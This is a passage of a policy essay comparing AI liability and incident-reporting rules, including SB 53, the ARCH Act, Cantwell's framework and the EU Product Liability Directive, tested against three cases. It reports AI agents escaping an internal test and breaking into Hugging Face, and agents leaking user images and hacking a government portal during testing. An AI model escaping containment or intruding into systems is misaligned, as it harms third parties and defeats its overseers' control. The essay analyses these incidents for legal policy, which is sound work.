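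Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that would give the government a larger role. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers should not release these models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet the standards. This proposal is closer to the Seveso rules than anything in the current state laws, because someone outside the company would reach a conclusion about a model's safety before it went into use.

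Cantwell's framework covers catastrophes, children's use of AI, and the use of AI in "consequential decisions". Developers would have to report safety incidents, including cases where a model unsafely improves itself or other models without human instruction. The framework is not yet a bill, and a committee aide told Roll Call that its enforcement mechanism was still undecided (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

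On the same day, Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, her proposal to make it easier to sue AI developers. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she described the aim as holding developers accountable for harms their agents cause.

Senators from both parties had called for tougher liability a week earlier, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. They wanted the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would apply both kinds of liability to hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

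Hawley had previously proposed the AI LEAD Act with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents the bill partly as a measure to protect children online. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue over defective designs or missing warnings. Senator Blackburn's March draft, which Barnes & Thornburg also compare to product liability, would impose a duty of care on companies that deploy AI as well as on developers.

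A "light-touch" federal framework described in The Fulcrum would instead have Congress avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits, and would not hold developers responsible when other people misuse their tools. That exemption would also block claims against developers over many catastrophes, since a terrorist who used a model to make a weapon would be misusing it.

### Three cases

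#### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that around 700 agents took part. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing.

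According to Slabe, two lawyers concluded in Lawfare that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The ARCH Act would not have applied either, because the known harm was far too small. Anthropic's draft covers both cyberattacks and models that evade control, but to block the models, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that they posed an imminent risk of much worse harm.

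A duty triggered by risk alone would have applied before the agents reached anyone else's computers. Under the British Act of 1974, exposing people to a risk is an offence even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to prove that better containment was not reasonably practicable, which would have been difficult because it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. But the Act protects only health and safety, so a similar duty for AI would have to extend to property and data to cover a breach like this one.

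#### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him in conversations over several months. They sued OpenAI for negligence and for supplying a defective product, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

A single death is far below every threshold. Even 60 similar deaths would not meet the definition in SB 53, because they would not arise from one incident. SB 53 does require a report if loss of control over a model causes a death, but a chatbot giving harmful answers to a distressed user is not clearly a loss of control. Anthropic's draft would not apply however many users died this way, because the deaths would not involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The ARCH Act could apply if the developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths within the same twelve months.

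Under a duty triggered by risk, a prosecutor would have to show that the chatbot exposed vulnerable users to a material risk, but not that it caused Adam's death, which is one of the hardest things to prove in a case about suicide. The developer would then have to show that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution, which might include stopping a conversation or directing the user to a crisis service. A conviction would not by itself compensate the family, who would still have to prove causation in a civil claim.

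#### An attack just below the threshold

Suppose criminals use a model to make a biological weapon. The attack kills 25 people, seriously injures 15 and contaminates property worth $900 million, but does not disrupt critical infrastructure. There are 40 casualties, so the attack falls short of both the casualty limit and the damage limit in SB 53. The law doesn't combine the two. If it used an addition rule like Seveso's, the attack would be well over the line:

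40/50 + $900 million/$1,000 million = 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7

California might still require a report, because SB 53 covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The state could argue that the developer's model had created a risk of many more deaths and that the actual number was a matter of luck. A judge could accept the same argument under Anthropic's draft and block the model to prevent a larger attack. But the ARCH Act would give the victims nothing, so they would have to prove negligence or sue on another ground.

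A duty triggered by risk would apply whether the attack had killed 25 people or 60. The possible number of deaths would affect how much the developer had to spend on precautions, and the actual number would probably affect the sentence.

| | Hugging Face breach | *Raine* | Attack with 40 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Arguably no report required | Probably no report required | A report may be required |
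| ARCH Act | No claim | No claim, unless the developer's models caused 99 other deaths within twelve months | No claim |
| Anthropic's draft | The government would have to prove an imminent risk of much greater harm | No power to block | The government could point to the risk of a larger attack |
| Duty triggered by risk | Applies if the duty covers property and data | Applies without proof that the chatbot caused the death | Applies |

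Slabe proposes a criminal offence for companies whose AI systems cause enough harm. As under the British Act, the burden of proof would fall on the defendant: a company that developed and deployed such a system would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. "Deployment" would include internal use, so tests like OpenAI's could qualify. Slabe models the offence on a 2023 British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud.

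Slabe's proposed offence would apply only above a statutory threshold of harm. He asks how many near misses the public will tolerate, but the offence would leave most of them unpunished unless the threshold were low.

### The law that covers ordinary harm now

In the United States, victims of AI harms below the catastrophe thresholds rely mainly on negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law. Axios reports that patients have sued health insurers over AI systems that allegedly denied them care their doctors had recommended. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, believes existing law can address many of these harms while Congress is deadlocked. State officials are also using existing law. In August, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws over the recent breaches, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter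 controls.

Some courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The ruling came early in the case and did not establish that the chatbot was defective. Ramakrishnan's observation that no state court has clearly settled whether AI systems are products still matters, because product liability is mainly state law.

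California has passed two laws that help victims of smaller harms because they apply regardless of how many people were hurt. AB 316 bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, though the company can still argue that it took ordinary care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. SB 243 gives people harmed by certain chatbots a right to sue the operator, which the website Humanoid Liability describes as the first of its kind in a state AI law.

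The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they need to prove is likely.

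The directive has no catastrophe threshold, and it abolishes two limits in the 1985 directive it replaces. The old law excluded property damage below €500 and let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at no less than €70 million.

Only individuals can claim under the new directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property or data used only for work. A European family in the Raines' position could therefore sue over a newly marketed chatbot without proving that its developer was careless. Hugging Face could not use the directive because it is a company, and the directive would not normally cover a model its developer had only tested internally. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside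 a commercial activity, so victims may have no claim under it against some developers that publish their models' weights.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people bring claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. A person who suffers discrimination or a purely financial loss because of an AI system must still rely mainly on national law, which varies among the 27 member states.

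### How far the duties should reach

The best reason to confine special duties to catastrophes is that ordinary liability works better for smaller harms. A large developer can pay damages for a single death or a stolen database, but not for a pandemic. A regulator that concentrates on catastrophes therefore addresses the harms that courts are least able to deter.

But this reasoning doesn't support the same limit for every company. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement suggests that a $1 billion loss would not necessarily bankrupt a leading developer, while a start-up with $20 million could become judgment-proof after an accident that caused $20 million in damage. Many harms that small companies could cause but not pay for would fall below a single $1 billion threshold.

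Narrow duties would also apply to few companies. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, published by the Chinese outlet Huxiu, Chen Yuli (2026) estimates that the size thresholds in Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover only five: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The thresholds cover companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators could examine five companies closely, but might be overwhelmed if a duty covered every business that develops or deploys AI.

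That small number is due to the size thresholds, not the definition of catastrophe. A legislature could require the same five companies to prevent smaller harms as well. Chen also suspects that the leading companies could follow the proposed rules most cheaply, while newcomers would face an expensive "ticket" to enter the market. This is a reason to keep the rules simple whatever harms they cover.

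A wider duty would probably affect everyday products more, and could make a developer overcautious, as in Ramakrishnan's example of questions about medicines. A "reasonably practicable" standard would reduce this problem because it requires only cheap precautions against small risks. But the developer would still have to assess thousands of possible uses, and might refuse to answer rather than defend its judgment in court.

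Supporters of wider duties can point out that no publicly known AI incident appears to have reached the thresholds in Anthropic's draft. A law limited to such catastrophes would therefore exclude everyone whom AI has demonstrably harmed so far. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary of the AI LEAD Act argues that liability gives companies a reason to put safety first when designing their systems, rather than rush them to market. Someone injured by a badly designed chatbot needs that protection even if no one else is injured.

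Small failures can also warn of larger ones. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has since admitted that its agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government portal, and Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a regulator that knew about the first ones might have made other developers check their test environments sooner.

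This is a strong argument for a low reporting threshold, but not necessarily for wider liability. The Seveso rules, for example, set separate thresholds for reporting accidents and for the operator's duties. Senator Mark Warner cited the Hugging Face breach when he introduced a package of AI bills in July. One of them, the Secure AI Development Act, would require secure testing of advanced models before release but make incident reporting voluntary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so a developer could still choose not to disclose an embarrassing near miss.

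A sharp threshold causes different problems depending on what it triggers. Suppose a careful developer's model causes $999 million of property damage. The developer would owe nothing under negligence. If the damage were $1.001 billion, the ARCH Act would make the developer pay the full amount, so an extra $2 million of damage would cost it more than $1 billion. Both sides would have good reason to spend heavily on valuation experts, and people with identical losses could receive full compensation in one disaster and nothing in another.

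The cutoff is less likely to distort safety decisions, because no developer can control whether a disaster kills exactly 49 people. It might matter more for the ARCH Act's twelve-month totals. A developer could track the number of deaths linked to its chatbot and restrict the product as the count approached 100. Restricting it then would save lives, but the developer would have had much less reason to act at ten deaths.
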